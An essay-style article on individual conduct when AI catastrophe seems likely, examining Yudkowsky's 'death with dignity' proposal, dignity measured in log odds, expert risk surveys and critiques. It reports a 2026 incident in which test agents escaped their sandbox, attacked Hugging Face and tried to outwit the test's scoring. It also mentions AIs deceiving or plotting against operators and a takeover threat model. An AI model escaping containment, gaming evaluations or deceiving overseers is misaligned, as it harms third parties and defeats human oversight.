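# Dignity and individual conduct when a catastrophe seems likely

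## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

The question is how a person should act when she faces an *expected catastrophe*, a disaster that she thinks is more likely than not to happen whatever she does. Moral philosophers have approached it by studying hopeless resistance, futile protest and the small contributions that individuals make to large efforts. Writers on artificial intelligence have also argued about it since 2022, because some of them expect AI to destroy or permanently cripple humanity and doubt that they can stop it.

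Ines is a hypothetical hospital pharmacist with two children and a mortgage. After some years of reading, she puts the chance of such an AI catastrophe at 60%. She can't write software and knows nobody in government. She could spare four hours a week and a little money, but she doubts that any use of them would noticeably change the risk. What would it mean for her to act well?

Ines is invented, but real people have asked her question. In the spring of 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, published a post in which he measured dignity by how much an act raises humanity's odds of survival. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, written within two weeks for alarmed readers, recommended patience, independent thought and no rash action. One lay reader replied that people on the forum seemed to want people like him to quit their jobs and borrow money for an advanced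 degree in machine learning, and that he couldn't judge whether they were right. Another person also favored quitting the job, but suggested spending the time in the sunshine.

### Outcome, choice and character

People disagree about such advice partly because some judge a choice by its outcome and others by whether it was reasonable given the evidence available. Suppose a river warden's gauge shows a 70% chance that the levee above a village will fail overnight. He wakes everybody and sends them uphill in the dark. The levee holds, but an old man falls on the path and dies. The outcome is worse than if the warden had gone to bed, yet he chose correctly on the evidence he had. If he had instead been too drunk to check the gauge and the levee had held, he would have chosen badly even though everyone was safe.

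Neither version includes his reason for acting. He may have roused the village because he cared about the people in it, or because he wanted to be in the newspaper. The villagers climb the same hill either way, and the evidence supports the climb equally well, but most people would think less of him if he did it for the publicity. The outcome, the choice given the evidence, and the character that the choice shows are therefore separate, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

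This separation matters more than usual when a catastrophe is expected. The outcome for Ines is probably terrible whatever she does, so if only the outcome counted, we would very likely judge her conduct no differently from that of a neighbour who never thought about the catastrophe. But we can still assess her choices and her character.

Moral theories differ on which of these matters most. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results or, in a common version, the best expected results given the evidence. Defenders of duty-based ethics think some acts are right or wrong in themselves, so breaking a promise or killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do more good. Virtue ethicists begin with character and ask what a brave, honest and just person would do.

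### Small chances and small effects

A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. A one-off event, such as the end of civilisation, has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so its probability expresses somebody's confidence, which can be better or worse founded. *Odds* express the same information as the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Ines gives survival a 40% chance, so her odds of survival are 0.4 divided by 0.6, or 2 to 3.

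A one-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival increases the odds by a larger proportion near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise from 50% to 51% increases the odds by about 4%, while a rise from 1% to 2% slightly more than doubles them.

The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If the levee has a 0.7 chance of failing, and its failure would drown thirty sleeping villagers, leaving them asleep results in 0.7 × 30 = 21 expected deaths. If sending the village uphill at night kills one person one time in ten, and nobody on the hill drowns, waking them results in only 0.1 expected deaths. The warden therefore chose correctly in waking them, even on the night the old man fell.

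The *counterfactual effect* of an act is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. If one warden rings a warning bell, and a second would otherwise have rung it five minutes later, the first warden's counterfactual effect is five minutes of extra warning, even though he did all the ringing.

If Ines spent a year of spare evenings campaigning for regulation, and this lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, she would save eight lives in expectation, since there are about eight billion people. That is more than most people ever save. Her evenings would also almost certainly change nothing, and her estimate of the risk would stay at 60% to many decimal places. When someone calls her effort futile, it helps to ask which of these facts they mean. The one-in-a-billion figure is the weak point, because nobody has measured it. The true effect could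 be a thousand times smaller, or the campaign could raise the risk if it is clumsy and sets people against the cause. Some philosophers also distrust any calculation in which a tiny probability multiplied by a vast stake settles what a person ought to do.

### Why some people expect a catastrophe from AI

Most of the argument about conduct and AI has come from two overlapping movements. The rationalists are a loose community, centred on the online forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason more accurately and took up the dangers of advanced AI early. Effective altruists try to find out where money and careers do the most good. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that backers of effective altruism call it an "intellectual project". It also reports critics' complaint that speculative disasters draw attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other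 harms that AI already causes.

The most pessimistic case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. Engineers train such a system rather than writing it line by line, and they cannot determine its goals by inspecting it. The system may therefore end up with different goals from the ones its training aimed at, and if it is more capable than its makers, it could pursue those goals over their objections. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) attributes much of this reasoning to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

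Such a system would not need to hate people to harm them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects short statements of this point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that human bodies are made of useful material and depend on many more resources nearby. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, thought the likelier danger was a machine that is indifferent to people and wipes them out while pursuing some other goal. The paper also includes a slower route, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors call gradual disempowerment. People lose influence over the economy, the state and other institutions, without any single machine having to seize control.

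The institute concludes from this that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies. Although it is the most pessimistic organisation in the debate, it does not say that effort is pointless. In the same appeal for funds, MIRI (2025) added that "the situation is not hopeless", since nobody has built superintelligence yet and governments could agree to stop.

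The worry reached more people after events in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The episode is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a system, but much weaker evidence that a future system would kill everybody, which would require capabilities these agents did not show.

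### How far informed people disagree

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the most-cited survey. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues how likely they think it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kauk reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

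AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a one-in-ten chance and 26% gave at least one in four.

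AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from only about a tenth of them. It thinks the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading companies. Critics charge that the survey exaggerates the danger. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because they misunderstand them. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. That is compatible with the survey, since a person can think a disaster is 10% likely and still worry mainly about something else, but it does suggest that few of the people who give that estimate live accordingly.

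A smaller poll had similar results. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about the long-term effect of AI on humanity. Nearly half expected it to be good and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A sample this small gives a rough indication at best.

Estimates are higher among self-selected respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the speakers began. The organisers had added a condition that AI development goes "unimpeded", which may explain part of the difference, but people who attend an event about extinction also tend to be worried already. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former staff of the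 leading AI companies in 2026 and acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high.

Estimates from named individuals need to be read for exactly what they predict and by when. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He was speaking for himself and rated the risk from present models low, as the Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.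 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% within a decade a not unreasonable estimate, but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

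*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Expressed as odds, the two differ by a factor of about ten million. Such lists mix dates and definitions, so they are useful for little beyond showing the range.

Forecasters still disagree. In an earlier tournament that Kauk cites, subject specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, differed by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, asked a panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. This is a different event again, because it would leave up to nine people in ten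 alive, whereas a permanent loss of human control might kill nobody.

If Ines asked a chatbot the question, it would probably answer "about 10%". Kauk gave the 2023 wording to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably did not reach their answers independently, so Ines should not count the chatbot's answer as another expert opinion for or against her view.

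All these numbers concern whether AI brings disaster. People often confuse that with the question of when advanced AI will arrive, but someone can expect it to arrive early and still expect it to go well. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers gave even chances that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098.

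Ines is gloomier than most of the researchers who answered but far more hopeful than Yampolskiy. Nobody, including Ines, has the evidence to show whether she is right.

### How bad the odds have to be

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what she is trying to decide. If catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening before she retires, her pension savings keep 90% of their expected use, and she should carry on saving. If the chance is 95%, they keep only 5%. An argument for running down one's savings therefore works only if catastrophe is both nearly certain and soon. The claim that prevention is pointless, and that only comfort or bearing remains, requires even more, because the odds must be both terrible and impossible for anyone to change. Near-certain defeat also distinguishes the purest cases of honourable resistance, in which the defenders cannot expect to win.

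Other arguments assume only that a catastrophe is likely. A card player who is losing takes risks that would be foolish if she were ahead, because playing safe would lose anyway. Gamers call this playing to your outs. It is poor advice for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and better advice for Ines, who puts it at 60%, provided that she is right. The argument that desperate times excuse harmful acts also depends on catastrophe being likely, but the worse the odds, the harder it is to show that the harm will achieve anything.

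Much of what a person should do is the same whatever the odds of catastrophe. Ines should be honest about what she believes and how sure she is. If she has reason not to help build something dangerous, or to do her fair share of a common effort, she has that reason even when the danger is below 50%. Heroic responsibility, the idea that a person is responsible for the outcome itself and can't use someone else being in charge as an excuse, has no probability threshold either. The case for working on prevention doesn't require high odds. One commenter on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, who thought Yudkowsky much too pessimistic, wrote that a risk of 0.1, or even 0.001, was ample cause for concern. He added that differences between 0.1 and 0.9 still matter for decisions such as career choice.

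People faced the same question long before computers. Another commenter in that discussion listed the Black Death, the Irish famine and the Holocaust among many other disasters, and pointed out that for those caught up in them, doom meant losing a family, a people or everything they had. Someone with a terminal illness is more certain of the outcome than any AI forecaster, but the death is her own, and she need not ask whether she is helping to cause anyone else's. The defenders of a doomed city share their fate, and may make it worse for the civilians behind them by fighting on. Nuclear war resembles the AI case because a few people could cause it and ordinary citizens have almost no influence over them. Whole generations have raised children under that threat without knowing the odds. Climate change differs from all of these because the damage is incremental. Each tenth of a degree does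 further harm, so effort is still worthwhile after a target becomes unreachable. Almost everyone who worries about the warming also contributes a little to it.

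## Dignity as a gain in the odds of survival

Yudkowsky talked about dying with dignity for months before he proposed a way to measure it. In early September 2021 he discussed advanced AI in an online chat with invited guests, and MIRI (2021) published a transcript that November without the guests' names. One guest asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were its dictator. He didn't know. He saw no way to avert catastrophe through hard work alone, and could only suggest preparing for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that proved his picture of the problem wrong in a helpful way. He thought that probably meant trying to die with more dignity on the "mainline", the course of events he considered most likely, because people who handled that course well would be better placed to use any miracle that came.

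Yudkowsky kept using the word in the discussions that MIRI published over the following months, and *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects the passages. He mostly used it to rank ways of failing. In one example, a company sets some situations aside to test whether its AI plots against the operators. Training the AI on those situations, which ruins the test, is an undignified way to die. Seeing the AI fail the test and carrying on regardless is less dignified, and never having thought of a test is less dignified still. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), which closed the series in March, Yudkowsky offered to describe either a scenario in which people die with an unrealistic amount of dignity or a realistic one in which they die much faster. Dignity in these passages means something like competence and seriousness under threat, which can be ranked without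 numbers.

In his post of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals its makers would be content to see it pursue, and was not going to try very hard either. He thought the chance of survival was so small that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%", which makes survival a hard goal to stay motivated by. So he proposed aiming instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival.

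### What was a joke

The post's date and its title, which announced death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, made readers wonder whether it was serious. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then advises the questioner to decide what to believe by working out what is true.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, cleared up most of the confusion about which parts were jokes in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares read and endorsed. The jokes were the title and the answer about April Fool's Day. Yudkowsky was serious about the gloom, the way of thinking he found motivating, and the suggestion that people who shared his pessimism adopt that way of thinking as a guard against fooling themselves. Bensinger found the title funny partly because believing the odds are bad isn't a strategy.

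To prevent misreadings, he added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and would become more hopeful if the situation improved. Its leaders were very pessimistic, but this was not much of a change. The Financial Times had reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

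Not everyone on the research team thought the chance of success was below 5%. Bensinger had run a survey about a year earlier, and the five MIRI researchers who answered put the probability of a disastrous outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He warned that these five might be more pessimistic or optimistic than the rest of the staff. Even so, their answers, read as chances of survival, range from 2% to 34%, and a reader who took the post for the institute's settled view would have missed that range.

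Readers also argued over what "0%" meant. Bensinger took it to mean a chance too low to estimate well, and low enough that a lot of progress would still leave it below 10%. He would have been shocked if Yudkowsky had said one in a billion. He could imagine a colleague meaning one in 100,000, though his own estimate was far higher. The figure can't have been literally zero, because doubling zero odds leaves them at zero.

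### How the measure works

If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the log odds of survival in base 2 are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The dignity of an act is the log odds if somebody performs it minus the log odds if nobody does. An act that doubles the odds therefore has a dignity of 1 bit, and one that halves them has a dignity of −1 bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds in bits | Chance after gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
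|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.6 | 57.1% | 17.1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky wrote that a project which doubles the *chance* of survival adds one bit. This is almost exactly right only when the chance is tiny. Doubling a 50% chance would make survival certain, whereas one bit raises that chance to about 67%.

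A graph of the chance of survival against the log odds is a stretched S, called a logistic curve. It is nearly flat at the bottom and top, and steep around 50%. Yudkowsky places humanity in what he calls the basement of this curve, where even a large improvement in the odds barely changes the percentage. Bensinger's respondents gave estimates at different points on the curve. One bit would raise the chance of survival from 34% to 51% for the colleague who put disaster at 66%, but only from 2% to 4% for the one who put it at 98%.

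A good reason to count in bits is that every project that doubles the odds gets one bit, regardless of when it finishes. Suppose the probability of survival is 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds. Together they raise the probability to just over 50%. The first project to finish adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds almost 17 points, although leaving out either one would have halved the final odds. Counting in percentage points would therefore give the last project a large share of the credit.

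Bits also allow partial success. A person who cares only about whether humanity survives, and who expects it not to, expects to fail whatever she does. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* describes Yudkowsky's proposal as a change from an all-or-nothing goal, that humanity should survive the century, to one that can be met by degrees, that one's own actions should raise the log odds of its surviving. If Ines adds a hundredth of a bit and everyone dies anyway, she has still achieved a hundredth of a bit. Whether thinking this way keeps people working is a separate question. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants, for the sake of argument, that maximising the log odds is right, and objects only to "dying with dignity" as a frame of mind.

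MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue, had earlier used the same curve to argue for giving up. Amber has invested in a company building drones to trade goods in poor countries, and she begs Coral, a security expert, to advise its careless boss. Coral puts the odds against the drones being secure at a million to one. With enough tact, she thinks, she might improve them to 200,000 to one, which is still 0.0% for practical purposes. She recommends triage, because a project with a 15% chance would be worth the trouble, as work might raise its chance to 30% or 80%.

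Measuring in bits reverses the ranking for the smaller of those improvements. Making the drones' chances five times better is worth 2.3 bits, while taking the other project from 15% to 30% is worth 1.3. Almost anyone choosing where to spend a year would still agree with Coral. Amber can put her money into another company, while humanity has only one future to work on. That difference explains why someone might keep working in the basement, but it doesn't help them choose between two projects there.

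For many such choices the scale makes no difference. If a person has a single estimate of *p*, the project that raises *p* the most also raises its log odds the most, so she will pick the same project on either scale. The scale can affect her choice when she isn't sure what *p* is.

### When the odds themselves are uncertain

This example is invented, and its arithmetic is worked out from the definition rather than taken from Yudkowsky or his critics. A donor is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1% and 10% sure that it is 50%. She can fund one of two projects. Project A adds one bit only if the chance is 0.1%, and Project B adds half a bit only if it is 50%.

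| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in the grim case (90% likely) | 0.1% → 0.2% | stays at 0.1% |
| Survival in the hopeful case (10% likely) | stays at 50% | 50% → 58.6% |
| Average gain in bits | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Overall chance of survival | 5.09% → 5.18% | 5.09% → 5.95% |

Project A gains eighteen times as many bits on average as project B. But B raises the actual chance of survival by 0.86 percentage points and A by 0.09, so B does about nine and a half times as much good, saving roughly 69 million lives in expectation against 7 million. A donor who chooses by average bits therefore funds the wrong project, because averaging the logarithms in effect treats her as someone who thinks survival has a 0.2% chance, when her beliefs taken together imply just over 5%.

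Commenters on the post noticed the problem. One compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss gives a better chance of survival, 0.55% on average. But its average log odds equal those of a flat chance of about 0.32%, so a person maximising average bits would turn it down. The commenter called this incoherent because it violates the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for consistent choice under risk.

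The same commenter noticed an odder consequence. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and somebody offers to find out which. Finding out doesn't change the danger, but it replaces an estimate of 0.55% with one of either 0.1% or 1%. When the chances are below 50%, this kind of change lowers the average log odds, here by about 0.8 of a bit. Someone trying to maximize average bits would therefore give something up to stay ignorant. Yudkowsky can't want that, since elsewhere in the post he describes dignity as working out what is true and letting nothing else influence the answer.

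Another commenter argued that it makes sense to favour work that would help if your model is wrong and humanity is nearer the middle of the curve than you think, since your efforts can do far more good there. Scoring by bits removes this reason, because a bit counts the same anywhere on the curve.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) supplies the mathematics behind this remark. It begins with the example of a campaign to get a bill through a city council. The bill might have a 50% chance because the councillors are undecided, or because they will follow the mayor, who has already made up his mind, though nobody outside knows which way. Lobbying is more useful when the councillors are undecided. The model assumes that a given amount of effort shifts the log odds by the same amount wherever they start. A small effort then raises the probability of success, *p*, by an amount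 proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. For a person who is unsure of *p*, the expected gain is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) − *v*, where *m* is her average estimate of *p* and *v* is the variance, a measure of how widely her estimates spread.

For the donor this comes to 0.048 − 0.022, or 0.026. For someone certain of the grim view it would be 0.001. So a small push that works equally well in the grim and hopeful cases is worth about 26 times as much to the donor. About 97% of its value to her comes from the hopeful case, which she considers only 10% likely.

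This doesn't mean she should always favour the hopeful case. A would match B if it added about 3.4 bits in the grim case instead of one. Forethought also cautions that the effect of a unit of effort on the log odds varies enormously between problems and can vary within a single one. In the grim case, there may be no project that adds a bit, or several that take little effort and that nobody has tried.

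Yudkowsky would probably dispute the donor's 10%. He argues in the post that plans for controlling AI that look fairly promising on paper have almost no chance of working in practice, and that surprises in such a field make things harder more often than easier. If he is right, she should give the hopeful case less than 10%. But her figure would have to fall to about 1% before A caught up with B, and three of the five MIRI researchers in Bensinger's survey put the chance of disaster at 70% or less. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech about the post, Speyer observes that the odds from a person's best model may be worse than the odds she would give after allowing for everything the model leaves out, and that she shouldn't confuse the two.

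### A defence of counting in bits

Someone in the thread defended the measure by comparing it to gambling. A gambler who expects to play many more rounds shouldn't stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of ruining her, even though the bet pays on average. She does better to stake a fraction each time and think in percentage growth. By the same reasoning, if humanity will get more opportunities to multiply its odds of survival, but none to add a large amount of probability at once, it makes sense to pursue those multiplications.

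The critic still objected that a person who expects the odds to double several more times should already think survival fairly likely, because a sensible estimate includes the improvements one expects. If the donor started at 0.1% and expected the odds to double ten more times, she should estimate about 50% now. Yudkowsky doesn't expect ten doublings. In the post, he expects a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, followed by more bad news and then everyone's death.

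The defender then explained the measure's purpose differently. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," the defender wrote, but dignity is a reward to chase in the short term, at least until humanity's odds are no longer very low. Another commenter compared this to training software to play video games. Programmers want the software to win, but if they rewarded only winning, it would never win early in training and would learn nothing. So they reward it for clearing levels and collecting key items, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes those rewards for the goal.

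This reply seems right to me as a defence of using bits in daily work, but it concedes the point about donors, because the absolute probability matters when they divide money between projects.

Yudkowsky's account of his own life fits this reading. He writes that he worked hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when survival looked to be around 50%, because the curve was steeper there and those times mattered more. Measured only in bits, an hour of equally effective work is worth the same anywhere on the curve, so he was deciding how much to sacrifice by looking at the probability.

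The donor can keep the logarithm and avoid the mistake by averaging the probabilities first and then converting the result to bits. Project B then scores 0.24 of a bit and A scores 0.03, so the better project ranks higher. This method loses some of the tidiness that made bits attractive, because a project that adds a full bit in both the grim case and the hopeful case adds only 0.45 of a bit to the donor's overall odds.

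One commenter suspected that the whole measure was a way to justify working on AI safety when the chances are close to zero. At the odds in the example, such work needs no special justification, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% saves eight million lives in expectation, even though the change looks negligible. The worry is more serious at far lower odds. Speyer cites Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens some unimaginable harm if he doesn't get it. Multiplying the tiny chance that he is telling the truth by the size of the harm seems to oblige you to pay. Speyer argues that if humanity's chances are so low that people need logarithms to track them, appeals to how good the future could be have the same defect. He also notes that quite small probabilities can matter in ordinary life, since people sensibly wear seatbelts against a risk of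 about one in a hundred million per short trip. Measuring in bits doesn't show where the ordinary cases end, because it only expresses the same small probability on another scale.

### The tombstone sense

Before defining dignity, Yudkowsky gives examples that involve no arithmetic. He imagines researchers warning the managers of an AI project that their system may be planning to deceive them, and the managers finding reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead. Everyone dies, but he calls this "a better look on our tombstone" than if nobody had tried to produce a warning. Similarly, he says that although MIRI's research failed, it would have been sadder to reach the end without having tried, wondering whether one serious attempt would have solved the problem.

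Dignity in this tombstone sense depends on how well people behaved before they died: whether anybody saw the danger, made an honest effort and took the warnings seriously. This is close to how Yudkowsky used the word in 2021, and it resembles older ideas of honour in defeat. A single person can also have this kind of dignity. Yudkowsky writes that someone who helps humanity die with one more point of dignity dies with a hundred points herself, and those hundred points don't measure anyone's odds of survival.

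The numerical and tombstone senses of dignity usually agree. Research that lets people see what an AI is planning makes survival slightly more likely, and it also reflects well on humanity. But they can conflict. Suppose a drunk technician floods a data centre and delays a dangerous project by a year, during which somebody finds a useful safety method. His blunder raised humanity's log odds of survival, so it was dignified by the numerical definition, but nobody would put it on a tombstone. Or suppose a scientist carefully and truthfully warns the public about a new kind of system, and a rival government concludes from the warning that the technology must be powerful and starts a crash programme to build it. Her conduct was admirable, but it lowered the odds of survival, so its dignity measured in bits was negative.

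The conflict in the scientist's case comes partly from hindsight. If she had good reason to expect the warning to help, her act had positive dignity on the evidence she had, and the rival programme was bad luck. But if she foresaw the reaction and thought it likely, the conflict is real, and she needs to know which sense of dignity to follow.

Yudkowsky's text supports measuring dignity by the odds of survival. When his imaginary questioner asks whether dying with dignity means calmly accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, he calls this ridiculous and asks how it would increase the log odds of survival. When he rules out running through the streets wailing, he appeals first to dignity and then gives a practical reason, that it would associate the belief in danger with people who can't control themselves. He calls the appeal to dignity a quicker way to reach the same answer as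 careful reasoning about consequences. Bensinger likewise described maximising dignity as another way to frame maximising the chance that humanity survives and flourishes. On this view, a sense of what is dignified is a guide to the odds of survival, and a person who can see that it is misleading should stop following it.

Some of the post doesn't fit the account of dignity as a gain in the odds of survival. Yudkowsky says that he has already earned a lot of dignity and can be a little kind to himself. The odds of survival next year don't depend on how much he did last year, so his past work would be no reason to rest if he cared only about raising them. He is relying on the ordinary idea that someone who has done a lot may stop for a while without disgrace. The post's warning against unethical plans also relies partly on this ordinary sense of dignity, since he asks why anyone should give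 up her principles for a plan that won't even work.

The senses are less confusing when kept apart. The chance of survival is the better guide for choosing between projects, and bits are a convenient way to record it, if one allows for doubt about the starting point. The tombstone sense is a judgement on conduct. Unlike the number, it can be used to distinguish the technician from the scientist, and it still applies when no available act would detectably change the odds. Small changes in the odds are hard to detect, so giving bits to two decimal places would be falsely precise. In a discussion of desperate measures, one commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that most people who think they have found a way to add a tiny amount to the odds are wrong, and often wrong about whether it helps or harms.

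### If nobody is left to care

A blunter critic in the thread rejected the idea of dignity. He argued that dignity exists only in human minds, so if humanity goes extinct, dignity doesn't matter. "Nature grades us upon what happens, not how hard we try," he wrote. Another reader replied that the post identifies dignity with reducing the risk of extinction. This answers the objection when dignity is meant in the numerical sense, because gaining dignity then means improving the chance that people survive, which a critic who cares only about survival has reason to want.

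The argument has more force against the tombstone sense. It depends on two assumptions, that good conduct has value only if somebody remains afterwards to appreciate it, and that nobody will remain after extinction. The second is true by definition if no other minds exist, but the first is doubtful. Suppose a nurse sits up with a frightened patient on the last night before an asteroid strikes, and by morning both are dead and nobody remembers what she did. The patient was still less afraid for those hours, and the nurse was still kind. Conduct like hers is good when it happens, and it would be strange if the asteroid later made it worthless. If lasting memory were necessary, most decent acts in history would have lost their value by now, since nobody remembers them.

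The nurse comforts somebody, however, whereas a species that records its warnings and then dies out may comfort no one. A defender of the tombstone sense has to say that seeing the danger clearly and making an honest attempt to avert it are good in themselves, even when they leave nobody better off. Many people believe this about individuals. They think better of a doctor who worked through the night to save a patient than of one who went home, even if the patient died without waking in both cases. Someone who doesn't share that judgement will see little value in this kind of dignity, and argument alone may not change her mind.

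The critic has a stronger case about priorities. Even if behaving well at the end is worth something, it is worth very little compared with eight billion lives and whatever would have followed them. A group that chose a noble gesture over a clumsy plan with a small but real chance of working would be making a mistake.

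## Hope, despair and honest belief about the odds

Yudkowsky had a psychological reason for proposing a smaller goal than survival. A researcher who can work only when she expects to win can easily respond to terrible odds by stopping work or by convincing herself that they are better than they are. Yudkowsky thought she could avoid both by aiming to improve the odds slightly.

### The argument for a smaller aim

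Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. People who need to expect victory in order to keep working will distort their beliefs when the odds are bad.
2. Someone who aims only to improve the odds a little doesn't need to expect victory.
3. The smaller aim still gets people to work.
4. The smaller aim leads them to much the same plans as the larger one would.
5. So people who think the odds are terrible should adopt the smaller aim.

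In *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, Cleo Nardo imagines someone who cares a great deal about humanity surviving the century but thinks nothing she can do has a decent chance of achieving it. People in that position often do nothing, even though some acts would help more than others. They lie in bed, or spend a big tech salary on short-term pleasures.

Nardo sees three ways out. You could change your psychology so that you do the most useful thing without needing encouragement. This would be ideal, but few people have managed it. You could change your beliefs by persuading yourself that something you can do makes survival likely, which Nardo calls "hope". Or you could change your goal, as Yudkowsky proposes.

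Changing either a belief or a goal is risky, because it may change what seems best to do. Nardo takes Yudkowsky to think that a false belief does more damage than a changed goal, since people infer other beliefs from it. Suppose Ines, the pharmacist, convinces herself that her campaign will probably get a treaty signed. Governments have ignored similar campaigns, so she has to explain why this one is different, and she decides that the ministers are secretly sympathetic. Now she trusts the wrong people and makes promises to her volunteers that she can't keep. If she had aimed only to make a treaty slightly more likely, she could have kept her old beliefs about ministers.

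One of Nardo's readers compared the change of goal to that of soldiers facing awful odds, who resolve to fight to their last breath rather than start believing in a miracle. The comparison supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because soldiers can fight to the last breath without improving their side's chances. Their new goal is closer to dignity in the tombstone sense than to a gain in the odds.

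Under the smaller aim, someone whose self-respect depends on adding bits also has a motive to overestimate how many she has added. Nobody can check whether, for example, her newsletter added a thousandth of a bit or subtracted that much. The writer Duncan Sabien avoids this problem by defining victory without reference to the odds. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice for people distressed about AI, quotes his suggestion that a person define victory as having done the best she could with what she had. He thinks that even human extinction could not then quite destroy her sense of who she is.

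Redefining victory because the real one is out of reach may be self-deceptive. A reader of Sabien's essay thought one version of this was, according to Ruby Bloom, who wrote *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* and reviewed other people's advice in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*. Bloom thinks doom may change a person's strategy but shouldn't change their values. Strategy and values are easy to keep separate in ordinary life. For example, a doctor in an epidemic wants everyone to live, and aims to treat forty patients today. She deceives herself only if she starts to think that treating forty patients was all she ever wanted.

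### Playing to your outs

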